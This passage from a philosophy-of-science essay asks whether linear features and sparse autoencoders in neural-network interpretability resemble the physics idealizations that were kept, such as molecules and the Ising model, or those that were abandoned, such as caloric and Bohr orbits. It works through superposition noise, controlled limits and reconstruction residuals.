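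Physicists knew that the assumptions behind the frictionless plane and the ideal gas were false but kept using them, whereas most users of caloric and the orbit believed the assumptions that later led physicists to abandon those models. This difference doesn't help tell in advance which models will be retained, because nobody can list the false assumptions they believe.

Even caloric had a controlled limit. Heat is conserved if none of it turns into work, and a reversible engine converts a smaller share of its heat as the temperature difference shrinks. Carnot's engine converted 26% of its heat in the earlier example, but it would convert only 0.6% between 42 °C and 40 °C. An engineer could have made the conservation of caloric more accurate by narrowing the difference. This limit supports a rule about quantities of heat, but not the claim that heat is a fluid. A controlled limit bears on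 a disputed assumption only if the shrinking quantity measures how false that assumption is, as the coefficient of friction does for the frictionless plane.

Until about 1920, when physicists began to patch it, Bohr's model looked better than it was because its corrections came from within the model. The kinetic theory of gases already needed a patch for its specific heats in 1876. If we had compared kinetic theory in 1876 with Bohr's model in 1916 by their corrections and residuals, we might well have ranked Bohr's model higher.

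### Three kinds of check

Luo and Chua argue that to justify using an idealized model, physicists must show that it is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic. Luo and Chua distinguish three ways of showing this.

An *intra-model* check varies a quantity within one family of equations to look for a controlled limit. Physicists do this when they shrink van der Waals's two constants to recover the ideal gas law. Such a limit isn't always available. The cosmological constant gives empty space a slight curvature, but physicists can't justify treating spacetime as flat by shrinking the constant to zero. The energy jumps when the constant reaches zero, so the curved cases do not approach the flat one smoothly.

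In an *inter-model* check, physicists test whether a feature of the idealized model also appears in models built another way. The earliest models of black holes were exact solutions of Einstein's equations, which physicists could find only by assuming perfect symmetry. These solutions had a horizon, which nothing inside can escape, and a singularity, where the curvature becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that both came from the symmetry. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise even without perfect symmetry, provided that gravity somewhere becomes strong enough to make even outgoing light converge. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such regions can form from ordinary starting conditions.

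This kind of check tests the posit itself, which a controlled limit often fails to do. But it also requires judging whether two models share the same feature. In the theorems, a singularity is a place where a path through spacetime ends, and the curvature there need not be infinite. Luo and Chua think the two notions are close enough to count as the same feature. But a generous reader could say with similar confidence that caloric reappears in thermodynamics as heat or entropy. The check is most convincing when the second model could easily have lacked the feature.

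A *measurement* check follows the history of a model's residuals. Luo and Chua stress that the structure of a residual can suggest its cause. If the error in a planet's predicted position repeats with a fixed period, astronomers can look for something periodic that they left out. One success or failure is weak evidence about a model. Newton's theory, worked out to a first approximation, gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's elliptical orbit turns, and some astronomers began to doubt the law of gravitation. Alexis Clairaut then took the calculation one step further and recovered the missing half, so the discrepancy had come from the incomplete calculation.

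In 1920 physicists could still hope that a better calculation would bring the model of electron orbits into agreement with measurements of neutral helium, because helium's two electrons make the calculation difficult. The case against the orbits became strong only when, after years of refinement, the model still disagreed with measurements in several unrelated cases.

Measurement can also support a model that has no controlled limit. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, makes predictions as a series of corrections. When Freeman Dyson extended the method in 1949, nobody had shown that the series converges. He wrote that his treatment was "justified by its success in applications rather than by its theoretical derivation". McMullin distrusted the unexplained techniques physicists used to remove infinities from such theories, however good the predictions were. Luo and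 Chua reply that success across such a wide range of experiments already gave physicists some justification for the techniques, and that the explanation physicists found in the 1970s added to it. This seems right, but the early success of the orbits also gave physicists some justification for using them.

### Counting molecules

The best evidence for molecules came from the French physicist Jean Perrin, who began measuring Avogadro's number, the number N of molecules in a mole, in 1908. He used a microscope to watch tiny grains of gum suspended in water. The grains jiggle constantly, which the kinetic theory explains by the uneven blows of water molecules. The same blows keep them from settling in a layer at the bottom. They should thin out with height, as the air does above the Earth:

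n(h) = n(0) e^(−Nwh/RT)

Here n(h) is the number of grains at height h, and w is the weight of one grain in water, allowing for buoyancy. In one series Perrin counted grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last, and found proportions of 100, 47, 23 and 12. For these grains w was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. At 20 °C, the fall from 100 to 12 over 90 micrometres gives an N of about 7 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

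Perrin also measured how far grains wander. Einstein had calculated that the average squared displacement in any one direction after a time t is

RTt/(3πηrN)

where η is the viscosity of the water and r is the radius of the grain. A grain of the size above should typically move about 8 micrometres in half a minute. If water were continuous, N would be infinite. Both formulas would then give a different world, in which the grains lie still at the bottom.

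Only the first method depends on the grains' weight, and only the second depends on the water's viscosity, so if Perrin had been wrong about either, the two values of N should have disagreed. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* recounts that he obtained a third value from the grains' rotation and collected thirteen determinations in all. Others came from radioactivity, black-body radiation and the scattering of light by the air, according to Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science*. All of them lay roughly between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³.

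*Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020) argues that the agreement supported the assumptions behind each method as well as the value of N. This is plausible, because errors in thirteen sets of assumptions would have had to give the same number by coincidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen disputes the usual account in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), arguing that realists who tell it as a proof that molecules exist distort both the work and its significance. On his view, Perrin showed how to connect the theory's quantities to measurements. But even on this more modest description, the agreement between the measurements needs an explanation, and no rival theory without molecules provided one.

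The caloric theory failed the same kind of test. Irvine's rule put absolute zero 160 degrees below the freezing point when applied to melting ice, but more than 1,000 degrees above the boiling point when applied to boiling water.

The Stern-Gerlach experiment seemed to confirm the Bohr orbit, but it turned out to measure an effect of spin. Agreement between methods supports only what the methods measure in common. Perrin's methods all measured the number of molecules, so their agreement left open what shape molecules have and what forces they exert. His evidence came half a century after Clausius's work, so a lack of independent agreement in a young field is not a sign that the things it posits don't exist.

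### The Ising model

Physicists dismissed the Ising model for decades and then kept it, which makes it a hard test for any list of marks. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved the simplest version. The model represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that can point only up or down. Two neighbouring arrows have energy −J if they agree and +J if they don't. At low temperatures most arrows should line up and make the material magnetic, but heat scrambles them at high temperatures.

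Ising found that a single row of arrows is not magnetic at any temperature above absolute zero. Reversing all the arrows beyond some point takes an energy of only 2J, however long the row is, so heat breaks up the alignment. He wrongly concluded that the same holds for a three-dimensional grid. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional version in 1944 and obtained a sharp transition, but most physicists still considered the model a mathematical curiosity. C. N. Yang recalled that colleagues spoke of people catching "the Ising disease". The historian Martin Niss told Quanta Magazine that physicists considered the model "fishy" because it left out so much (*The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science*, 2020). As late as 1966, a review of experiments on magnets found the model inadequate for a real ferromagnet.

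It did better with liquids and gases. If an up arrow stands for a cell that contains a molecule and a down arrow for an empty cell, the grid becomes a crude fluid, called a lattice gas. Physicists tested it near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. At the critical temperature, a small departure of the density ρ from its critical value changes the pressure P according to

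|P − P꜀| ∝ |ρ − ρ꜀|^δ

The exponent δ describes how flat the curve is. Luo and Chua give the values that physicists were comparing in the mid-1960s.

| | δ | Halving the density difference divides the pressure difference by |
|---|---|---|
| Classical theories, such as van der Waals's | 3 | 8 |
| Measurement | about 4.2 | 18 |
| Ising model | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 37 |

The Ising model missed the measured value by 1.0, only slightly less than the classical theories' 1.2, and its error was almost seven times its stated uncertainty. A sceptic could have rejected both on this number alone.

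The later history was better evidence. Luo and Chua report that refinements of both the model and the experiments brought their values closer together, for δ and other quantities. Physicists now calculate a δ of about 4.79 for the three-dimensional model, and measurements on fluids have moved close to that. Much of the original gap therefore came from the 1964 calculation and the measurements, as the Moon discrepancy had come from the calculation. *History of the Lenz–Ising model 1965–1971* describes a "quite sudden change" in physicists' opinion of the model in the early 1960s. Duminil-Copin writes in *100 years of the (critical) Ising model on the hypercubic lattice* that the model has since been central to many of the major advances in statistical mechanics.

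By these marks, the Ising model would have looked like a candidate for abandonment in 1950. Everyone knew it was false, which counted against it. No measurable quantity could be varied to make a real magnet approach a grid of two-way arrows, and nobody had measured such arrows independently. Only its residuals, the differences between its predictions and measurements, later justified keeping it.

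Physicists did not come to believe that the grid was real, either. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, notes that models of this family misdescribe what a fluid consists of and how its parts interact. They work because very different materials behave alike near a critical point, which physicists call *universality*. Physicists explain universality with renormalization, a procedure that repeatedly replaces each small block of a system with a single averaged element. This removes most of the microscopic detail, and systems with the same number of dimensions and the same basic symmetry end up with the same exponents, whether they are made of arrows or argon atoms. The explanation also shows which quantities the model can't be trusted to predict, such as a particular fluid's critical temperature.

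Physicists therefore retained ideas in two ways. They retained molecules as things that exist, but the Ising grid as a reliable way to calculate certain quantities. Potochnik thinks the second kind of retention is typical of science. In *Truth and Reality*, she extends her point about the ideal gas law to science in general, and argues that scientists gain knowledge of causal patterns, or regular ways in which one thing depends on another. Her account fits the Ising model well, but it doesn't separate the retained models from the abandoned ones, because caloric also captured a pattern, the exchange of heat in mixtures. Potochnik accepts that some realists will find her standard too low.

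### The argument from precedent

Someone who hopes that physics can tell us about neural networks might argue as follows:

1. The models that physicists retained had certain marks, and the models they abandoned lacked them.
2. Linear feature decompositions have these marks.
3. Researchers will therefore probably retain linear features.

The conclusion is ambiguous because linear features could survive as real parts of the network, as molecules did in matter, or only as a useful model, as the Ising grid did. A useful model might be enough for someone who wants to monitor a network, but the claim that the network computes with features requires them to be real parts of it.

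The first premise rests on only four models, two retained and two abandoned. If a mark were unrelated to a model's fate and each model independently had a 50% chance of having it, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both retained models had it and neither abandoned one did. With six such marks, the chance that at least one separates the models this way is about 32%.

The four cases are also famous, and people remember them because their outcomes were so clear. Norton's *Small-r realism* (2026) describes how much the choice of cases can matter. Laudan's list of successful but false theories suggests that scientists eventually abandon most theories, but when the philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from an inventory, he found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of them. For 40 laws, the figure was 12.5%. Norton doubts that even a random sample settles the matter, since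 theories in different fields and centuries have too little in common for a simple proportion to carry over. For the same reason, a tally of cases from physics can't justify applying a mark to neural networks. We need a reason to expect that models with the mark posit things that exist.

If several methods that can go wrong in unrelated ways agree, their agreement is hard to explain unless they are measuring the same real thing. This holds for neural networks as well as for gases. Being able to improve a model through corrections from within does not give a similar reason to think it describes something real, because Bohr's model improved in this way even though its orbits were not real.

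Luo and Chua describe a standard for arguments that cross between fields, under which similar equations are not enough. Physicists can define the energy of a gravitational wave precisely only in an idealized spacetime that is flat at infinity. To defend the claim that real gravitational waves carry energy, Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli compared them with electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. They showed that the equations are alike and also that the same check works in both cases, since an observer far enough from the source can measure the wave with a known error. By this standard, a formal resemblance between a sum of features and a series of corrections in physics is only a starting point.

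Hindsight is another problem for the first premise, because we know which marks to examine partly from knowing which models were retained. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whose argument Norton discusses, holds that scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. In 1820 nobody could compare caloric with a theory of heat based on the conservation of energy, because no such theory existed. Hindsight also mattered when Norton and Jonathan Bain traced theories of the electron from J. J. Thomson's experiments of 1897 to modern particle physics. They found that one mathematical expression, from which physicists derive the electron's behaviour, had stayed remarkably stable. Norton stresses that they could identify it only in retrospect, and that Thomson would have had no reason to pick it out.

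Norton nevertheless rejects Stanford's pessimism. He thinks it absurd for a modern astronomer to treat Ptolemy's error as a reason to doubt that the planets circle the Sun, since the astronomer has strong evidence that Ptolemy lacked. This is a good answer for astronomy but less reassuring for interpretability, where researchers have been training sparse autoencoders on language models for only a few years and have had little time to think of alternatives.

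Another objection is that we may not be able to test a model's assumptions separately. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that philosophers usually assume we can divide a model into accurate and inaccurate parts, divide its target into relevant and irrelevant parts, and match the accurate parts to the relevant ones. He thinks many of the best models do not allow this, because their false assumptions make the mathematics possible. His first example is the ideal gas law. He thinks we can't really say what the law would look like without its idealizations. This is a poor example, because van der Waals's equation and the virial expansion provide much of the answer, and physicists can correct separately for the size of the molecules and for their attraction.

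Rice has a stronger case in the theory of phase transitions, which treats a piece of matter as infinite. In the equations for a finite piece, quantities can change steeply but always smoothly, and a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinite piece. Luo and Chua side with philosophers who reply that a large but finite number of molecules is enough to explain what we observe, since no instrument could tell a very steep change from a sharp one.

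Even so, the objection is serious for linear features. A sparse autoencoder relies on three assumptions at once: features are one-dimensional, they add up, and only a few are active at a time. Its dictionary depends on all three, so researchers who drop one have to train a new dictionary. They can't hold the old features fixed and see how much that assumption distorted them, as physicists can when they add friction to a model of a frictionless plane.

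We need evidence about networks to judge whether the second premise is true, though many researchers find it attractive. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls features "idealized neurons" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, and he is struck by how often the same ones form in different networks. But physicists have retained some idealizations and abandoned others, so we can't tell from the name which kind features are.

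### What changes when the weights are known

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might not follow, because researchers know far more about a network than physicists know about nature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know all of a network's weights, the trained numbers that determine what it computes. They can work out its response to any input, repeat an experiment exactly and change any internal value. A physicist in the same position would know all the fundamental particles and forces and be able to move any atom. Yet even with this knowledge, researchers do not understand how networks do what they do. To explain a network's behaviour, they still have to posit features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to subatomic particles.

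This access makes some checks easier than in physics. Researchers can compare a decomposition with a complete description of the network's arithmetic, which no undiscovered law can overturn, and measure the error on any input. They may still have missed a better way of dividing the arithmetic into meaningful parts, so Stanford's worry applies to the choice of decomposition but not to the weights.

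Independent agreement is harder to achieve. Perrin's thirteen methods drew on different phenomena, from the drift of gum grains to the decay of radium. Two methods of finding features may use the same recorded activations and rely on the same assumption that features are directions, so their agreement could result from that assumption.

The comparison with subatomic particles is also misleading in one respect. Physicists could discover that they had left molecules and electrons out of their account of the world, but researchers already have every number in a network, and a feature would be a pattern among those numbers. A closer precedent is the continuous fluid of fluid mechanics, which Norton uses to show that a well-supported theory need not be literally true. Water consists of molecules, but equations that treat it as continuous describe its averaged behaviour extremely well. Physicists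 kept the continuous fluid after they had accepted molecules because they could calculate when the averaging works. It works when the flow is much larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and it fails in very thin gases and very narrow channels. To claim this precedent for linear features, researchers would need a comparable quantity that they can measure in a network and use to tell when a description in terms of features is accurate.

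## Whether linear features are the limiting case of a more accurate description

Linear features would have two of the marks, known falsehood and a controlled limit, if researchers presented separate, straight directions as a deliberate simplification and could measure how far a network departs from it.

### Simplification or literal claim

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that there is good evidence for the weak version, that some or many of the features a network uses are linear. He thinks that finding many linear features does little to support the strong version, that all or nearly all of them are.

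Neither version of the hypothesis is much like the ideal gas law, because both could be literally true, whereas users of the law know that no gas obeys it exactly. The counterpart of the law would be a claim that features are never perfectly straight or separate but come close enough for many purposes.

Some recent proponents do describe linear features as an approximation. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and changing activations, concedes that not all representations are perfectly linear but holds that many high-level abstractions "behave as approximately linear features". Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law. Looking back on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith judged that the field had since moved away from the strong version of the hypothesis. He now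 values sparse autoencoders more as an approximation and an exploratory tool than as a way to find a network's true variables.

Other statements of the hypothesis either allow no error or set no limit on it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers often invoke the hypothesis informally, and offers a formal version in which an activation is exactly the sum of its concepts' vectors. Shi and colleagues define the same sum as approximate but don't limit the error. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier work has not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable, and argues that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place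 in the model, what counts as a feature, and the data.

"Approximately" can also express doubt rather than deliberate simplification. Galileo knew that his groove had friction and which way it would push the ball. People who call features approximately linear usually haven't said what the straight directions leave out or which way the omission skews the results. Linear features therefore only partly qualify as a known falsehood, much like the gas laws before Clausius listed the assumptions behind them.

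### Smith's case against the strong version

The strong version matters because one plan for making AI safe depends on it. The plan is to list all of a network's features and check whether each is dangerous. Smith points out that the plan also requires every feature to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions hold, a large enough list of features completely describes the network.

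Smith doubts the second assumption because a program can contain variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output. A loop that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we can understand the counter only by understanding the loop. He also doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and the facts about dogs don't determine which a network should use.

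His main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, and tacitly if the system merely behaves in accordance with the rule. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move after searching two hundred moves ahead. The choice has good grounds, but perhaps no part of the program represents them. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up every rule would need further rules for using what it had looked up. Similarly, a direction for Arabic text shows where the network stores the result of recognizing Arabic, but not how the network recognizes it.

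One reply from defenders of linear features is that language models are not chess programs. Smith accepts this, and says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He uses chess only to show that tacit knowledge is possible, so the example doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

Another possible reply is to drop the requirement that people can understand every feature. The loop counter might itself be a direction, in which case the strong version would still be true. This reply is consistent, and Smith agrees that the two assumptions are independent, but it makes the strong version harder to test. If a direction has no recognizable meaning, researchers have to show that the network uses it before counting it as a feature.

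A defender of the hypothesis can also broaden the definition of "linear". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a consensus, formed after an early draft of the paper came out, that a feature may occupy a plane or a larger flat space and still count as linear. The hypothesis survives under this definition, but it no longer implies that a single number describes each feature. The term "latent heat" likewise stayed in use while the claim behind it changed.

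Smith thinks the weak version is enough for much useful work. Researchers can find an example of a worrying feature without a complete list of the network's features, but they need that list to certify that the network contains no worrying features.

### Noise from overlapping directions

Even if every feature is a straight direction, the features interfere with one another when there are more of them than dimensions. Shi and colleagues separate this interference from the other parts of a reading. If we subtract the bias from an activation **x** and measure the rest along the direction **d**ᵢ, we get

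**d**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + **d**ᵢ · **e**

The first term is the strength we want. The middle term is a sum over all the other features, each of which contributes its own strength multiplied by its overlap with **d**ᵢ. The last term comes from the error. If the directions were all at right angles to each other, every overlap would be zero, and so would the middle term.

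Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√m, which is about 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions. Suppose 50 features are active, each with a strength of 1. Their contributions to the reading of some other feature are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical total is √50 × 0.032, or about 0.22. The reading is therefore 0 ± 0.22 for an inactive feature and 1 ± 0.22 for an active one.

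That could be a problem because a network may have a great many inactive features. The table assumes 100,000 of them and counts each one that reads above 0.5 as a false alarm.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Noise with 50 features active | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.22 | about 1,300 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.16 | about 80 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.11 | usually none |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.07 | none |

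False alarms outnumber the active features by about 25 to 1 in 1,000 dimensions, but almost disappear in 4,000. The noise is the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions, so this ratio plays the same part as the density of a gas. As it shrinks to zero, a simple reading along each direction becomes exact.

Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce their overlap. Under a bound that Shi and colleagues review, 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0315, and random directions have 0.0316. Overlap also depends much less on the number of features than on the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. That is roughly as crowded as a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, the width of a small modern language model.

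These figures are averages. If the overlaps of all 50 active features reinforced one another, the noise would be 50 × 0.032 = 1.6, more than the signal. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. So how small the ratio has to be depends on how a researcher or the network's next layer reads the features.

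### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy models are a good place to look for a limit in which the linear description holds, because the experimenters chose the features and could compare every reading with the true value. Shi and colleagues report that features sharing dimensions in these models formed opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra as well as pentagons.

The triangle shows that errors can be avoided without keeping overlaps small. It fits three features into two dimensions, with 120 degrees between any two directions, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The readout replaces negative values with zero and recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an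 input with no active features.

There are therefore two different limits. When a layer gets wider and its features stay the same, the overlaps shrink. When features get rarer, training tends to pack more of them together, so the overlaps can grow, but they cause errors less often. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues for this reason that angles alone don't measure interference correctly. Overlap does little harm when features rarely occur together, and may even help when they often do. The paper proposes "effective interference", which combines the overlap with how the two features occur in the data.

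The toy models don't test whether features are linear, because the experimenters designed them to be. Each network received a list of feature strengths and compressed it by adding up one direction per feature. Interference measures how inaccurately we read linear features, assuming they exist. Similarly, the limits of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model didn't test whether electrons have orbits.

### Measuring the limit in large models

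Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) come closest to a measurement in large models, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They first trained toy networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues. When the networks represented nearly all their features in superposition, the error usually fell in inverse proportion to the width, and it was roughly proportional to the average number of active features.

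They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In each model, a matrix turns the final activation into a score for each token, and each row of the matrix is one token's direction. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and found that the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as one over the width. The part of the prediction error that depends on width fell almost as fast, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts this part by about 47%.

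This regularity holds in real models, but it provides little evidence about features such as French or sarcasm. Designers build tokens into the model, so nobody has to discover their directions. Random directions would show the same trend in overlap, because it follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements support an interpretation of the final matrix but don't show why error falls with width in the rest of the network.

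For features in the middle of a network, we would need to know the true directions and how many are active, and a sparse autoencoder only estimates these. We would also need to change the width while keeping the features the same. A physicist can expand a sample of carbon dioxide and still have the same molecules, but a wider language model is a separately trained network. It may learn more features and use more of them at once, so the ratio of active features to dimensions might not shrink.

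Deep learning theorists use limits as physicists do. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list infinite width and infinite depth alongside physical examples such as a gas with infinitely many particles. The network limits are meant chiefly to explain how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues hope for a "physics" of learning and describe interpretability as the corresponding biology. On that view, a controlled limit may be too much to require, since biologists established that animals have hearts without one. However, biologists could cut an animal open and find the heart without first assuming its shape.

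### Settings that researchers control

Researchers can more easily vary the number of active features and the size of the dictionary, because they set both when they train a sparse autoencoder, but changing these settings does not change the network.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates the problem with the number of active features. The experiments used toy data with known features, in one case 50 features in 40 dimensions, and autoencoders that allowed different numbers of features to be active at once. When the allowed number differed from the true one, the autoencoders learned wrong directions. The learned directions overlapped least at roughly the true number, which may help researchers find it. Unlike lowering the pressure of a gas, which makes the ideal gas law more accurate, allowing ever fewer active features eventually makes the dictionary worse.

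Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error, but the limiting case is uninformative. Smith credits the researcher Leo Gao with observing that a large enough dictionary could have one direction for every activation in the data. That dictionary would rebuild each activation perfectly with a single active direction.

The problem arises well before that point. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The sparsity penalty would favour this dictionary because it needs one active direction per input instead of two, even though the network has only six directions. A defender can answer that language models cover a huge variety of subjects, so a dictionary of limited size has no room for a separate entry for every combination.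 But this answer depends on the dictionary being small enough, which undermines the idea that larger dictionaries converge on the true features.

### Days of the week

To test the disputed assumptions, the limit would have to be defined by how far a feature departs from a single direction. Engels and colleagues looked for features that depart as far as possible from a single direction. They called a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes turns it into two independent features, or into two that never occur together. For example, a feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if knowing one gave no information about the other.

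They searched by grouping dictionary directions that point in similar ways. In GPT-2 they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In a larger model, Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions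 about days, so having a circle does not ensure that a model can calculate with it.

They also found that in Mistral 7B, "very early" on a day lay closer to the day before, and "very late" closer to the day after. This suggested that position on the circle measures time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady rate, the later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by at most about a minute. An equally large move off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late, changed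 it by one to two hours.

This result restores some of the case for one-dimensional features. If each day is a separate state, seven directions might describe the days better than one angle does. Gupta and colleagues also tested something close to additivity. They took 16-token web extracts ending in a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter of each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, or by about 87% in squared terms, so to that extent a day adds the same thing whatever text comes before it.

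Uncertainty fits less well. Gupta and colleagues found that when a sentence left open whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation stayed near one of the days and moved towards the centre, about a quarter of the way when the odds were even. We might expect both directions to be active at half strength, which would put their sum midway between the two days. The researchers warn that separate states are especially likely for weekdays, because there are only seven, and that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

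### Covering a circle with straight directions

As a hypothetical example, suppose a network represents a continuous quantity, the time on a clock face, as a point on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary covers the circle with k evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time. The error is largest for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/k from each. The best approximation uses one of them with strength cos(π/k), which leaves an error of length sin(π/k).

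| Directions | Worst error | Average share of squared length missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 7 | 0.43 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 0.26 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03% |

With 100 directions the reconstruction is nearly perfect, and the error continues to shrink as the dictionary grows. But the dictionary lists 100 separate features for what is a single variable in the network, an angle. We can learn that the variable is an angle, and that the hundredth direction is next to the first, only by comparing the directions with one another, as Engels and colleagues did when they grouped them.

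In Norton's terms, the 100 directions are a good approximation of the circle but a bad idealization of it. They describe where the points lie with a small, predictable error. An idealization would be a second system, here a network with 100 separate features, and that network has properties the original lacks. Adding directions doesn't remove those properties. In the limit the error is zero, but the system has infinitely many separate features instead of one angle.

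Four directions can also rebuild the circle exactly if two may be active at once. They point right, left, up and down, in opposite pairs because strengths can't be negative. The point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.5 of "up". This description is closer to the truth, since it uses two coordinates for a position in a plane, but training a sparse autoencoder discourages it because the strengths add up to 1.27 on average, compared with 1.00 for the 100 directions, which makes the penalty higher. Engels and colleagues give the same reason for expecting autoencoders to cover a circle with many directions. An exact fit also doesn't identify the axes, because turning all four directions by 10 degrees gives another exact fit.

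The example suggests a quantity that could control the limit. Suppose a feature's activations occupy only an arc of the circle, reaching an angle φ either side of the middle. A single direction through the middle then leaves an error of at most sin φ, which is 0.17 for 10 degrees and 0.03 for 2 degrees. As the arc narrows, the feature becomes one-dimensional, so φ plays the same role as the coefficient of friction. For the weekdays as a single feature, φ is 180 degrees and no single direction is adequate. For one day at a time, the shifts of up to 6.3 degrees that Gupta and colleagues measured would leave an error of about 0.11 within the plane of the circle. Researchers could measure such angles for many features and use them to predict where one direction is enough.

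## What linear features leave unexplained, and whether corrections reduce it

The angle φ describes the error for a single feature, but researchers more often measure the residual of a whole dictionary. Two of the marks, shrinking residuals and corrections from within, depend on this residual.

### Two ways to measure the residual

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. We add up the squared errors over many activations and divide by the total we would get if we replaced every activation with the average one:

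fraction unexplained = Σ|**x** − **x̂**|² / Σ|**x** − **x̄**|²

Here **x̂** is the reconstructed activation and **x̄** is the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than using the average every time. Some researchers divide by Σ|**x**|² instead, which gives a lower figure. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 100, the activations scatter around it with a mean squared distance of 25, and the mean squared error is 5. The unexplained fraction is then 20% by the first formula and 4% by the second.

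*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the second formula and reports that dictionaries for several language models recover more than 70% at every layer and more than 80% at most layers. These figures exclude fewer than one in a thousand tokens, those whose activations are ten to a hundred times as long as the rest. In ten layers of Qwen3-8B, those tokens account for essentially all of the error.

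A small residual is weak evidence that a network has learned the features in the dictionary. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all the dictionaries explained 80–90% of the variance. But dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70m explained about the same share whether or not the model had been trained, and an untrained model has learned nothing. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which directions are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one line, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct them without error.

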